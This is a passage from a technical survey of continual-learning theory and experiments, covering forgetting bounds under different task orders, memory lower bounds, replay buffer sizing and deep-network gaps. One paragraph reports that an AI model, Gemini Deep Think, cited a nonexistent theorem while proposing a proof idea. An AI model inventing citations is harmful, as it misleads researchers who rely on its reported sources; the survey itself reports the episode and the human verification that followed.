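Without recurring tasks, the learner can forget almost everything. In the earlier case of slowly drifting tasks, for example, the solution sets could be lines through the joint solution that turn through a right angle in 100 steps of 0.9 degrees. A learner that starts on the first line keeps 98.8% of its initial distance to the joint solution, because each step multiplies that distance by cos 0.9°, or about 0.9999. By the end its error is perpendicular to the first line, which makes its loss on the first task almost as large as possible. Evron and colleagues use a similar construction but place most of the tasks close to the first, which brings the average forgetting after k tasks within order 1/√k of the maximum.

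Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle prevents this. If the distance to w* barely falls during a cycle, all the moves in that cycle must be short. Yet together they visit every solution set, so the weights must already have been close to all of them. From this argument Evron and colleagues derive an upper bound for T ≥ 3 tasks and k fits, once there have been more than T cycles:

forgetting ≤ min { T²/√k, T²(d − r)/(2k) }

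Here d is the number of parameters, r is the largest number of directions that any task determines, and forgetting is scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. Worst-case forgetting is at least T²/(24ek). After 1,000 cycles through 10 tasks (T = 10, k = 10,000), this lower bound is about 0.00015, while the upper bound T²/√k equals 1 and so gives no information. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, a later paper by Evron and colleagues, lists an improved upper bound of order T³/k by Kong and colleagues, which is 0.1 in this example, ignoring constants.

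Cycling through the tasks can still be better than random order for some collections of tasks. In *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) derive bounds for the cyclic method that some systems of equations attain exactly. They explain why one cycle is enough when all the feature vectors are parallel or perpendicular, and why cycles beat random order when the vectors are only weakly correlated. With 100 mutually perpendicular observations, for instance, a cyclic learner finishes after 100 fits, while a learner that draws them at random needs about 519 on average to see each one. But in a test that Evron and colleagues designed to be difficult for cycles, with 128 single-observation tasks in two dimensions, the learner forgot less with random order.

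### Random order

If the learner instead draws each task at random from the collection, with repetition, the 2022 paper bounds the expected forgetting after k fits by 9(d − r̄)/k, where d is the number of parameters and r̄ is the average number of directions that a task determines. When d exceeds r̄ by a million, the bound is uninformative until about nine million fits.

To remove the dependence on d, Evron and colleagues showed that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to a single gradient step on a different objective. For each task, let

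f(w) = ½ (distance from w to the task's solution set)²

The gradient of f points from the nearest solution to w, and its length is the distance between them, so a gradient descent step of size 1 lands exactly on that solution, the projection of w. At (2, 1), for example, the nearest vector that fits observation 1 is (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0), and one step reaches (1, 1). A task's original squared error is at most a constant times f, so bounds for stochastic gradient descent on f also give bounds on forgetting. The first such bound was of order k^(−1/4) after k fits, regardless of the number of parameters. After 10,000 fits this is 0.1, ignoring constants.

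*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) proves that no learner can guarantee an average loss better than order 1/k after k draws, because some tasks may not have come up yet. If one task in a collection of k differs from all the others, the learner has about a 37% chance of not drawing it in k attempts. If that happens, the learner has to guess the task's labels, and an error on this one task adds order 1/k to the average loss. At k = 10,000, the older upper bound was about 1,000 times this lower bound.

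Most of this difference came from analyzing the learner's final weights. The squared lengths of all the moves add up to at most the initial squared distance to w*, so their average over k fits is at most that squared distance divided by k. The expected squared length of the next move equals the average squared distance to the tasks' solution sets, which limits the loss. A learner that returned its weights from a randomly chosen step, or the average of all its weights, would therefore achieve a loss of order 1/k. But a continual learner normally uses its latest weights, and their loss can rise from one fit to the next even though they never move farther from w*.

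Levinstein and colleagues narrowed the difference by not letting the learner fit each task completely. It uses either continual ridge regression or a limited number of gradient steps. Both versions again correspond to one gradient step per task, but effectively a smaller one, for which better bounds are available. If R is the largest norm of any task's data matrix, a fixed penalty of λ = R²(ln k − 1) guarantees an expected loss of at most

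5R²‖w₀ − w*‖² ln k / k

For R = 1 and k = 1,000, λ is about 5.9, and about 16 gradient steps of size 0.01 per task give the same guarantee. Choosing either value requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. Increasing the penalty over time removes the factor ln k and attains the optimal order 1/k. By the same reasoning, the learner should take fewer steps on later tasks.

Later work showed that the learner without a penalty does equally well. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the bound for this learner to order k^(−1/2). *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, April 2026) improved it to k^(−3/4). Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) presented a proof of the optimal rate,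 1/k.

AI models found that proof. Gemini Deep Think related the problem to a conjectured inequality in operator theory, but cited a nonexistent theorem to support it. Dereziński and Dong gave the idea to ChatGPT Pro, which proved the inequality, and then verified the argument themselves. The proof starts from a sequence of k + 1 random fits. Deleting any one of them leaves a sequence with the same distribution as k fits. The amounts by which the k + 1 possible deletions raise the squared distance sum to at most three times its initial value. On average, then, one more fit lowers the squared distance by at most 3/(k + 1) of its initial value, and this decrease equals the expected squared length of the next move. The bound holds for any number of parameters and any angles between the tasks.

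Regularisation is therefore not needed to reach the best rate on jointly realizable tasks in random order, although it may still improve the constants. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gives a simpler proof, which also covers steps that overshoot the projection. Its results extend to linear classification, where a task's solution set contains every weight vector that separates the classes by a fixed margin. If one vector separates the classes in all the tasks, forgetting is at most of order (log k)²/k.

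Random order helps even when no task repeats. Evron and colleagues were the first to prove this, with a bound of order T^(−1/4) for a single pass through T tasks, and Attia and colleagues improved the bound to 13/√T. Near-total forgetting is therefore very unlikely in a long, randomly ordered sequence of tasks, though a deliberately chosen order can cause it.

### Choosing the next task greedily

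Each fit lowers the squared distance to w* by the squared length of the move, so picking the task that requires the longest move seems sensible. Tsipory and colleagues study this rule and a variant that picks the task with the highest current loss, which is easier to compute because it needs only predictions on the remaining tasks. Both rules tend to put dissimilar tasks next to each other.

In their experiments, greedy orders converged faster than random ones. One test used 50 synthetic regression tasks, each of which determined the weights along 10 of 100 directions. Another used 50 two-class problems drawn from the CIFAR-100 photographs. It trained a linear classifier on frozen features, with a ridge penalty on the distance from the previous weights. Estimating the losses from 1% of the images (five per class) worked about as well as using all of them.

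The worst case is much worse if each task may come only once. For a model with d ≥ 30 parameters, Tsipory and colleagues construct d − 1 jointly realizable tasks on which both greedy rules end with a loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), where the maximum loss is 1. With 1,000 parameters and 999 tasks, this bound is about 0.125, and adding more tasks of this kind does not reduce it. For random order, the 13/√T bound falls below 0.125 at about 11,000 tasks. In the constructed sequence, the greedy learner's loss on earlier tasks slowly rises, and the single-pass rule prevents it from returning to them.

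If the learner may return to earlier tasks, its loss under the longest-move rule is at most of order k^(−1/3). In the synthetic experiment, repeating tasks helped greedy orders and slowed random ones, but this did not always hold for the photographs. A hybrid that starts greedily and switches to random order once the moves become short keeps the guarantee for random order. It performed better than random order but worse than the purely greedy rule.

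Placing similar tasks next to each other may be better for keeping regret low. The last task also matters, because two endpoints at the same distance from w* can have different average losses, and the one with the lower loss usually lies on the solution set of a task that resembles many others. Greedily minimising the distance to w* therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest loss.

### When the tasks have no common solution

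All these guarantees assume that the solution sets share a point, and a single wrong label can remove it. Suppose the running example gains a third observation, with x = (0, 1). A label of 2 would agree with (1, 2), but noise has raised it to 3, so the three solution lines now form a triangle. A learner that fits the observations in turn cycles forever through (1, 3), (0.5, 2.5) and (0.5, 3), and never reaches the pooled least-squares solution, (0.67, 2.67). Its total squared error is 1 at the first point and 0.5 at the other two, compared with 0.33 for the pooled solution.

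The Pythagorean argument fails here because w* no longer lies in every task's solution set, so fitting a task can move the weights away from w*. Label noise puts w* outside some solution sets even when all the tasks share one true vector, as in the earlier calculations where the learner's error stopped falling.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* quantifies the damage for a learner that takes one gradient step per task. Let η be the step size and σ*² the average squared length of the individual tasks' gradients at the joint solution, which is zero if that solution fits every task. Up to logarithmic factors, and for step sizes well below the stability limit, the expected excess loss after k steps is at most of order

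‖w₀ − w*‖² / (ηk) + ησ*²

With a fixed step size, the first term vanishes over time but the second does not. Smaller steps reduce the second term but slow the decline of the first. If k is known in advance, the best step size makes the bound fall as σ*/√k for large k. A learner that fits each task completely cannot make this trade-off, so a penalty or early stopping becomes useful again when the data are noisy.

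### Deep networks

Training a deep network on one task after another can still be described as a sequence of projections, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) study networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For a ReLU network without bias terms, that power is the number of layers.

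Their learner minimises each classification task's loss plus a small penalty on moving away from its previous weights. As the penalty tends to zero, the direction of its weights approaches the direction reached by a sequence of projections, one per task. Each projection moves the weights to a nearest point in the set that classifies every example in the current task with a margin of at least 1. In a linear model these sets are convex, meaning that they contain the line segment between any two of their points. Because the sets are generally not convex in a deep network, there can be several nearest points, and a projection can move the weights further from those that solve all the tasks.

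A counterexample needs only four parameters and two tasks of one example each. The model's output is

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

Both examples have the label +1, and their features are approximately (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Because the second feature has opposite signs in the two examples, a joint solution has to rely on the first, which requires u₁ to be at least 2. But the first feature is small, and the shortest move that fits either example alone changes only u₂ and v₂. A learner that starts at zero therefore keeps u₁ at zero, and after each fit it misclassifies the other example, however often the tasks recur. A linear classifier trained in the same way on the same two examples would approach a joint solution. The failure also occurs for a range of similar data and in any task order, and Schliserman and colleagues extend it to starting points other than zero by adjusting the data.

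They do prove convergence for a learner that starts close enough to a joint solution. Its distance to the set of joint solutions shrinks exponentially with the number of fits, whether the tasks come in random or cyclic order. The theorem assumes that the output changes smoothly with the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows smooth variants such as squared ReLU. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of every penalised training problem, which an optimiser for deep networks cannot guarantee. A similar result holds for regression if no label is zero.

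The guaranteed rate depends on the ratio between the number of layers and the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights. Sensitivity typically grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee becomes weaker for deeper networks. This agrees with experiments by Guha and Lakshman in which deeper networks forgot more, although a weaker upper bound does not prove that deeper networks must forget more.

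Schliserman and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may start near a joint solution, because they often have a low loss on new tasks before any further training. However, the theorem requires the starting weights to be close to those of a joint solution, which a low loss does not guarantee even in linear regression.

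## How much memory does matching joint training require?

For squared loss, a learner can summarise any number of observations exactly in about d² numbers. Most other losses have no exact summary of fixed size. For example, if a model predicts the same number w for every observation, its total absolute error Σ|yᵢ − w|, plotted against w, has a kink at every label. These kinks identify all the labels, so a learner has to keep every label to reproduce the curve exactly.

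Approximating such a loss can also take a lot of memory. *Tight Bounds for the Subspace Sketch Problem with Applications* (Li, Wang and Woodruff, 2019) studies how many bits a learner must keep to compute the total loss of any given parameter vector to within a factor of 1 ± ε. For absolute error, the learner needs at least about d/ε² bits, up to logarithmic factors, however it compresses the data. The same bound holds for several losses that statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers, such as the Huber and Cauchy losses. At an accuracy of 0.1%, 1/ε² is one million. For squared error, about d² log(nd) bits are enough to compute the loss exactly.

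### Can least squares manage with fewer than d² numbers?

A learner that always returns the pooled ridge estimate cannot store less than the Gram matrix. Suppose λ = 1 and the current estimate is (0.5, 0). Observation 1 of the running example gives this estimate, and so does observation 1 combined with an extra observation, x = (0, 1) with y = 0. Observation 2 then arrives, with x = (1, 1) and y = 3. The pooled estimate becomes (1, 1) if the old data were observation 1 alone, and (1.125, 0.625) if they included the extra observation. The learner's memory must therefore distinguish the two histories, because the earlier estimate was the same for both.

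To match joint training exactly, a learner must also store different memory states for any two old datasets with different Gram matrices, because some future observation would lead to different pooled estimates. The Gram matrix is a symmetric d-by-d matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so an exact match takes memory of order d².

Clarkson and Woodruff (2009), in *Numerical Linear Algebra in the Streaming Model*, show that an approximate solution also needs memory that grows with d². Their algorithm reads the data once and must return a w for which the length of the error vector is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. With enough observations, this takes at least about d² log(nd)/ε bits. In the proof, Alice encodes a long random string of bits in a data matrix, runs the algorithm on it and sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory. Bob continues the run with added entries, chosen so that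 the regression solution reveals one particular bit of the string. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so the memory has to carry about as much information as the whole string.

Clarkson and Woodruff's memory bound is larger than the Gram matrix by a factor of 1/ε because it covers streams in which the entries of the data matrix arrive in any order and can change later. A learner can add xxᵀ to its Gram matrix only if it has the whole vector x at once. When observations arrive whole, as they usually do in continual learning, the learner can compute the exact solution with about d² log(nd) bits of memory.

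Memory of order d² is still hard to avoid in that case. *Space lower bounds for linear prediction in the streaming model* (Dagan, Kur and Shamir, 2019) proves a quadratic lower bound on memory for approximate linear regression and for finding an approximate linear boundary between two classes. A learner with less memory may be able to compensate with more data. *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error* (Sharan, Sidford and Valiant, 2019) shows that a learner with at most d²/4 bits needs at least about d log log(1/ε) observations to come within ε of the true vector, while d observations are enough with about d² log(1/ε) bits. Because log log(1/ε) grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks, the theorem establishes that a learner with less memory needs more data but leaves open whether it needs much more.

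### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

The Gram matrix stays the same size no matter how many tasks there are. But *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that for some classification problems, memory has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

The setting is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the standard framework in learning theory. The learner faces k tasks in turn, each a distribution over labelled examples. It can draw unlimited examples from the current task, and only its memory is limited. Some classifier in a known class labels every task correctly, and with 99% probability the learner must end with an error rate of at most ε on each task. The class has VC dimension d, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Each data point takes b bits to store.

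For some such classes, Chen and colleagues prove that learning k + 1 tasks requires memory of order kdb/ε. A single classifier from the class takes up about db bits. With 100 tasks and an error limit ε of 1%, training therefore needs about 10,000 times as much memory as storing the finished classifier, ignoring constants. Roughly d/ε examples are enough to learn one task, so the learner can do little better than keep a separate sample from every task.

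The proof's construction divides the inputs into k regions, one for each of the first k tasks. All the examples in these tasks are positive, so a learner that always answers "positive" makes no mistakes on them. The last task contains negative examples from one of the regions, and the learner has to tell them apart from the positive examples it received there earlier. It cannot know in advance which region this will be, so it must remember the positive examples from all of them.

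The proof turns this into a game with three players. Alice has the first k tasks, Bob has the last one, and Charlie has a single test example. Alice trains the learner and passes its memory to Bob, who trains it further and passes the memory to Charlie, who must label the example. The argument would fail with only two players, because Alice could send Bob one classifier that fits her tasks, and Bob could label accurately by using his own list of examples where the list applies and her classifier everywhere else. Charlie receives only the memory, so the final classifier has to fit into it, and Bob's list may be far too long. In the simplest version, Alice has kd positive examples, each in one of kd possible positions. If her message is much shorter than kd bits, it contains almost no information about the example that matters, and Bob then needs about kd bits to describe his negative examples.

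Going through the task sequence several times sharply reduces the memory required. With c passes, Chen and colleagues need about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, up to logarithmic factors. If k/ε is 10,000, that is 100 times db with four passes and 10 times db with eight. Their algorithm uses a form of boosting, which trains a series of classifiers, gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by voting. The combined classifier is usually not a member of the original class. A learner that must return a member of the class can need about kdb/(c³ε) bits, so its number of passes must grow roughly as the cube root of k/ε to bring memory down to db. The boosting algorithm can reach db with a number of passes proportional to the logarithm of k/ε. Several passes may be realistic for a robot or a self-driving car, which often returns to similar surroundings.

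The lower bound also depends on requiring low error on every task. In the construction, a learner that labeled the whole affected region negative would fail completely on one old task and make no mistakes on the others. With 100 old tasks, its average error would be about 1%, and it would need almost no memory.

### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, reach a broader conclusion from a strict definition of "optimal". They use a criterion that each parameter vector either passes or fails on each task, such as having an average loss at or below some threshold. An optimal learner must have parameters that pass on all the tasks so far, after each task in every possible sequence from a given collection. It must also treat two tasks identically if the same vectors pass on both.

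The joint solution may not be optimal in this sense. In the earlier example with a single parameter and labels of 0 and 2, the joint solution w = 1 has a squared error of 1 on each task. If the threshold is below 1, the joint solution fails both tasks, and no learner can be optimal for a collection that contains both.

"Perfect memory" means remembering solutions rather than data. Knoblauch and colleagues group vectors that pass and fail exactly the same tasks in the collection. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one vector from every group that has passed all the tasks so far. The theorem requires a collection rich enough that, for any group, some sequence of tasks rules out all the others. If the learner has lost a group, later tasks may leave only that group. Peng and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that their ideal learner cannot store less than the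 full set of joint solutions.

Perfect memory can require little storage if the set of remaining solutions has a simple shape. In linear regression, for example, one solution and the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit describe the whole set. Nobody knows a comparably short description for the solutions of a deep network.

An optimal learner has to find a vector that passes every task, which means finding a point in the intersection of several sets. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is NP-hard when the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (bounded regions with flat faces). A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known. The paper's example is a linear model that passes a task if its error on every observation is at most ε.

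That example does not seem to support the conclusion. Its conditions are linear inequalities in the parameters, so linear programming can find a vector that satisfies them all, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. A learner that had kept the inequalities could therefore solve the problem efficiently, so the obstacle is memory. For deep networks, finding a vector that passes every task may well be intractable in the worst case, but someone with all the data would face the same search, so learning in sequence does not cause this difficulty. Peng and colleagues accept the hardness result but assume that a common solution exists, so the learner never has to decide whether there is one.

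Knoblauch and colleagues also use their memory result to explain why replay has tended to outperform penalties on weight changes in experiments. This explanation is plausible because stored examples preserve some information about which solutions still work for earlier tasks. However, the theorem applies to learners that never fail, so it doesn't establish which approximate methods perform better.

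### Memory points for logistic regression

All these lower bounds allow for data in which almost any detail may matter later. Real features often vary mainly along a few directions, and a learner can then manage with much less memory. If the old feature vectors span only r directions, r vectors are enough to describe their Gram matrix exactly. The method in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* turns such vectors into artificial memory points.

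In linear regression, the memory points are the eigenvectors uₖ of the Gram matrix, with the eigenvalues γₖ as their weights. While training on a new task, the learner adds the penalty

Σ γₖ (uₖᵀw − uₖᵀw_old)²

which compares the new and old models' predictions at the memory points. If w_old is the joint solution for the old data, the penalty is exactly the excess loss on those data. In the running example the memory points are about (0.85, 0.53), with weight 2.62, and (0.53, −0.85), with weight 0.38. The vector (2, 1) differs from the joint solution (1, 2) by 0.32 in its prediction at one point and by 1.38 at the other. Squaring and weighting these differences gives 0.28 + 0.72 = 1, the excess loss from the earlier calculation. The learner needs no old labels for this, because the old model's predictions take their place.

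For logistic regression, the penalty compares predicted probabilities using the logistic loss. The gradient of the old loss is always a combination of old feature vectors, so it lies in the r directions they span. Khan and Swaroop showed in 2021 that r suitably weighted memory points can therefore reproduce this gradient exactly at any given w. But the right weights change as w moves, and calculating them requires the change in predicted probability on every old example, so the learner would still need the old data.

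The practical method keeps the weights on the memory points fixed while it trains on a task. It then chooses new points and weights so that the curvature of the memory's loss matches the combined curvature of the new data and the old memory. In linear regression, this loses nothing if the memory has enough points. In logistic regression, the curvature depends on the parameters, so the match becomes less accurate as later tasks change them.

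On Split-ImageNet, which divides the ImageNet photographs into a sequence of tasks, a memory equivalent to 0.3% of the data gave 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary replay with the same amount of memory. With 2%, the method reached 74%, which is 3.6 points below the 77.6% from training on all the data at once. These results are for logistic regression, and the paper leaves deep networks to future work.

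### How large should a replay buffer be?

A replay learner keeps m random examples from each of the T − 1 old tasks and trains on them together with n examples from the current one. It minimises the sum of the average losses on the T tasks, which estimates the pooled loss with every task weighted equally.

For fixed parameters, the error of this estimate is easy to calculate. If the loss varies between examples with variance σ², an average over m examples has variance σ²/m, and the sum over all the tasks has variance

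σ² ((T − 1)/m + 1/n)

*Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the reciprocal of the bracket the effective sample size, N_eff = 1/((T − 1)/m + 1/n). The table shows its value for ten tasks with 10,000 examples each. Because N_eff refers to a sum of ten losses, the third column converts it into the number of examples, spread evenly over the tasks, that would estimate the average loss equally well.

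| Stored per old task | N_eff | Equivalent number of examples | Sampling error relative to storing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 111 | 30 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 1,110 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 10,989 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

With 100 stored examples per old task, the learner has 10,900 examples, but they are equivalent to only 1,110 because the old tasks' losses are so uncertain. More data from the current task would hardly help, because N_eff cannot exceed m/(T − 1), or about 11.1 here, even with unlimited current data. Doubling the buffer would double N_eff to about 22.

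If only the average loss matters, the buffer does not have to grow with the number of tasks. When a buffer of M examples is divided equally among the old tasks, the variance of the estimated average loss is at most about σ²/M, however many tasks there are, plus a small term for the current task. But each old task's share of the buffer shrinks as tasks accumulate, so the estimate of that task's loss gets worse. A guarantee for every task separately requires a growing buffer, in line with the lower bound of Chen and colleagues.

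Training fits the learner's parameters to the stored examples, so the loss on those examples then understates the loss on new data. Gong and colleagues bound this difference by a term proportional to 1/√N_eff, multiplied by a measure of how much information the parameters contain about the training examples. A second term accounts for the drift that arises when a network adapts its features to the buffer. An older bound, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025), shrinks as one over the square root of the total number of buffered and current examples, so current data can make up for a small buffer. The calculation above makes this hard to believe when all tasks count equally, because examples of the current task do not measure the model's performance on earlier tasks.

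Both formulas concern the difference between a model's loss on the training examples and its loss on new data. This difference can be small even when both losses are high, so neither formula measures forgetting.

Peng and colleagues' 2023 paper on the ideal learner bounds the loss itself, assuming that one parameter vector minimises the expected loss on every task. With high probability, the total expected loss after replay exceeds the lowest possible total by at most the sum of one error term per task. For an old task with s stored examples and a model with d parameters, the term is of order √(d log d / s). Quadrupling the buffer therefore halves the old tasks' terms, and storing 1% of their data makes these terms about ten times as large as storing all of it would. The bound is the same whichever examples the learner stores, provided it does not choose them by their content. It is informative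 only if s is much larger than d log d, which is about 6,900 examples per task for a model with 1,000 parameters.

*Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate for regression tasks that share one true function, where each task's inputs are transformed versions of earlier inputs. For example, each task might rotate the same digit images by a different angle. If each task stores at least s examples and all T tasks have equal weight, the average squared error is at most of order 1/(Ts), times a factor that depends on the noise and the number of parameters. With ten tasks of 10,000 examples each, storing a tenth of the old data gives a bound ten times as large as storing all of it. The bound improves as tasks accumulate because each task adds labels with independent noise.

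Weighting each task by its number of available examples gives a smaller bound, inversely proportional to the total number of examples, but the bound then applies to an error weighted the same way. In the example, the current task would account for 53% of that error and each old task for about 5%.

The 2026 theorem also requires storing more examples from each task than the model has parameters, up to logarithmic factors, which the paper lists as a limitation. Replay can help with far fewer examples. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the large gain in accuracy with just ten stored examples of each earlier digit.

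## Why do deep networks fall short even without forgetting?

The summary of old data in linear regression is exact only if the features stay fixed. A deep network learns its features along with its final layer, so a summary computed with the current features may leave out details that are needed after the features change.

A network can fall short of joint training even if it keeps everything it has learned. In Schliserman and colleagues' four-parameter counterexample, a joint solution has to use the first feature, which the sequential learner never learns to use. Saving a copy of the network after every fit would not help, because every copy gives that feature a weight of zero. Any weighted sum of the copies' outputs does the same, so it cannot classify both examples correctly.

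Long training can also make a network worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. Hess and colleagues argue that forgetting and loss of plasticity together do not explain the whole gap. They attribute the rest to the co-observation effect, the benefit of training on examples from different portions of the data at the same time.

### Random chunks from one distribution

Most continual-learning experiments divide the data into portions that differ, usually by giving each one its own classes. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) removed the differences by dividing each dataset at random into chunks with equal numbers of images from every class. On CIFAR-100, offline training reached 73.7% accuracy. DER++, a replay method, reached 63.4% on ten such chunks and 53.0% on ten tasks with different classes. Half of the 20.7-point gap between offline training and DER++ on the ten tasks therefore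 appeared without any change in distribution. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the share was 47%.

Methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation and several forms of replay, did no better than ordinary gradient descent on random chunks, except for some replay methods when the chunks were about as small as the replay buffer. With 50 chunks of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images each, accuracy was only about 45%.

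Lee and Storkey attribute the shortfall to forgetting. Their network fitted every chunk perfectly, but its accuracy on each one quickly fell to its accuracy on unseen images once training moved to the next. Averaging the weights saved at the end of each chunk raised accuracy at the smallest chunk sizes by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.2 on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. The averaged network also remained more accurate on old chunks than on unseen images. When the chunks were small, however, its accuracy was still far below that of offline training.

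In linear regression, averaging the chunks' separate least-squares fits only approximates the pooled solution, because it weights every chunk equally regardless of how much information its data carries. In the earlier one-parameter example, the separate fits of 2 and 1 average to 1.5, but the pooled solution is 1.8 because the first observation carries four times as much information as the second. Lee and Storkey prove that this difference vanishes as random chunks grow, because the chunks' Gram matrices, scaled for size, become nearly identical. They don't prove a corresponding result for deep networks.

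Pretraining narrows the gap if the pretraining data resemble the new data. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, splitting CIFAR-100 into chunks of 100 images lowered accuracy by about 10 points. On a dataset of aircraft models, which have little in common with most ImageNet classes, splitting the data into small chunks lowered it by about 30 points.

### Keeping every checkpoint

Falling accuracy on old chunks shows that the network forgets, but not that forgetting causes the whole gap. To test whether it does, Hess and colleagues compared incremental and offline joint training with two learners that train on one chunk at a time. The first, naive sequential training, updates one network on each chunk in turn. The second, an ensemble, stores a copy of that network after every chunk and joins the features of all the copies.

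They then froze each network and used all the training data to fit a new linear classifier, known as a linear probe, to its features. Because the probe is trained jointly, the comparison measures only the quality of the features. A real continual learner would also have to train its final layer in sequence, so it could do worse.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the supposed mechanism. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, a combination neither task contained. The ensemble beat the naive network, but both forms of joint training did better still, because the clean and noisy images had shaped the same features.

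The main experiments split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into four random chunks each. Some networks were trained with labels, and others by self-supervised methods, which don't use labels. Barlow Twins teaches a network to produce matching features for two altered versions of an image, and I-JEPA teaches it to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible part. All four stages had the same number of training steps, and their total matched the offline run. Because joining four copies quadruples the number of features, Hess and colleagues also tested an ensemble compressed to the original number by principal component analysis. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent after the last chunk.

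| Training | Naive sequential | Ensemble | Compressed ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, CIFAR-100 | 64.64 | 70.39 | 70.25 | 74.29 | 75.18 |
| Labels, ImageNet-100 | 78.27 | 80.55 | 80.57 | 82.75 | 83.68 |
| Barlow Twins, ImageNet-100 | 69.25 | 71.25 | 71.53 | 73.50 | 76.42 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet-100 | 53.83 | 59.82 | 58.83 | 62.64 | 69.35 |

On CIFAR-100, the naive network ended 10.5 points below offline joint training. Keeping every checkpoint recovered 5.8 of those points, training on old and new chunks together recovered another 3.9, and starting from scratch recovered the last 0.9. With labels on ImageNet-100, the three gains were 2.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. The gain from training on old and new chunks together was about twelve times its standard error in both cases, and it persisted when Hess and colleagues divided ImageNet-100 into 8 or 12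 chunks.

On CIFAR-100, incremental joint training reached 68.2% after two chunks and 72.5% after three. The ensemble reached 70.4% after four chunks, so training on four chunks separately gave a worse result than training on three together. The same was true on ImageNet-100 with labels.

Without labels, the step from incremental to offline joint training was the largest of the three, at 2.9 points for Barlow Twins and 6.7 for I-JEPA. Hess and colleagues attribute this step to loss of plasticity. Uneven exposure to the data may also account for some of the difference. With equal training budgets, the incremental model in the CIFAR-100 runs made about 208 passes through the first chunk but only 25 through the last, whereas the offline model made 100 through each.

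### Replay and distillation

Replay lets a network train on old and new examples together, so it may do more than prevent forgetting. Hess and colleagues stored 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier chunk of ImageNet-100, which they describe as about 3, 15 and 30% of the data. Their training budget implies chunks of about 31,500 images, which would make the shares 4, 20 and 40%. They also tested distillation, which stores no old images. When training with labels, they used Li and Hoiem's method, which keeps the network's old outputs roughly constant. For Barlow Twins, they used a self-supervised counterpart called CaSSLe.

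| Method | Labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 1,250 images per chunk | 79.41 | 69.68 | 54.79 |
| Replay, 6,250 images per chunk | 80.55 | 71.63 | 56.59 |
| Replay, 12,500 images per chunk | 81.27 | 72.59 | 60.21 |
| Distillation | 79.93 | 72.07 | not tested |
| Ensemble | 80.55 | 71.25 | 59.82 |
| Incremental joint | 82.75 | 73.50 | 62.64 |

According to Hess and colleagues, the middle buffer matches the ensemble, and the largest closes half the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. In final accuracy, however, the largest buffer closed 33% of that gap with labels, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA, where the gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard error. With I-JEPA, the middle buffer ended 3.2 points below the ensemble. "Half" is a fair description of the results with labels and with Barlow Twins after the third chunk, when the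 largest buffer had closed 56% of the gap in both cases.

Hess and colleagues conclude that large buffers restore some of the benefit of seeing data together, whereas distillation only preserves what the network already knew. With labels, distillation ended slightly below the ensemble. But CaSSLe, a distillation method that uses no labels, ended 0.8 points above the ensemble, closing 36% of the gap to incremental joint training. The largest buffer closed about the same share with labels. Since CaSSLe never mixes old and new images, beating the ensemble does not by itself show that a method benefits from seeing data together.

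### Is the ensemble an ideal learner?

The ensemble retains everything the network has learned, which is less than the data contained. Each copy starts from the previous one and trains only on its own chunk. An ideal learner would keep improving a single set of features, using whatever it had retained from all the earlier chunks.

Hess and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. The naive network forgets between chunks, which may leave its later copies with worse features, so they built a second ensemble from networks trained with distillation. It gained nothing with labels and only a little with Barlow Twins, and it still performed clearly worse than incremental joint training, so forgetting between copies does not seem to explain the gap. The control does not test a learner with a richer memory, because distillation also passes on only the previous network's outputs on new images.

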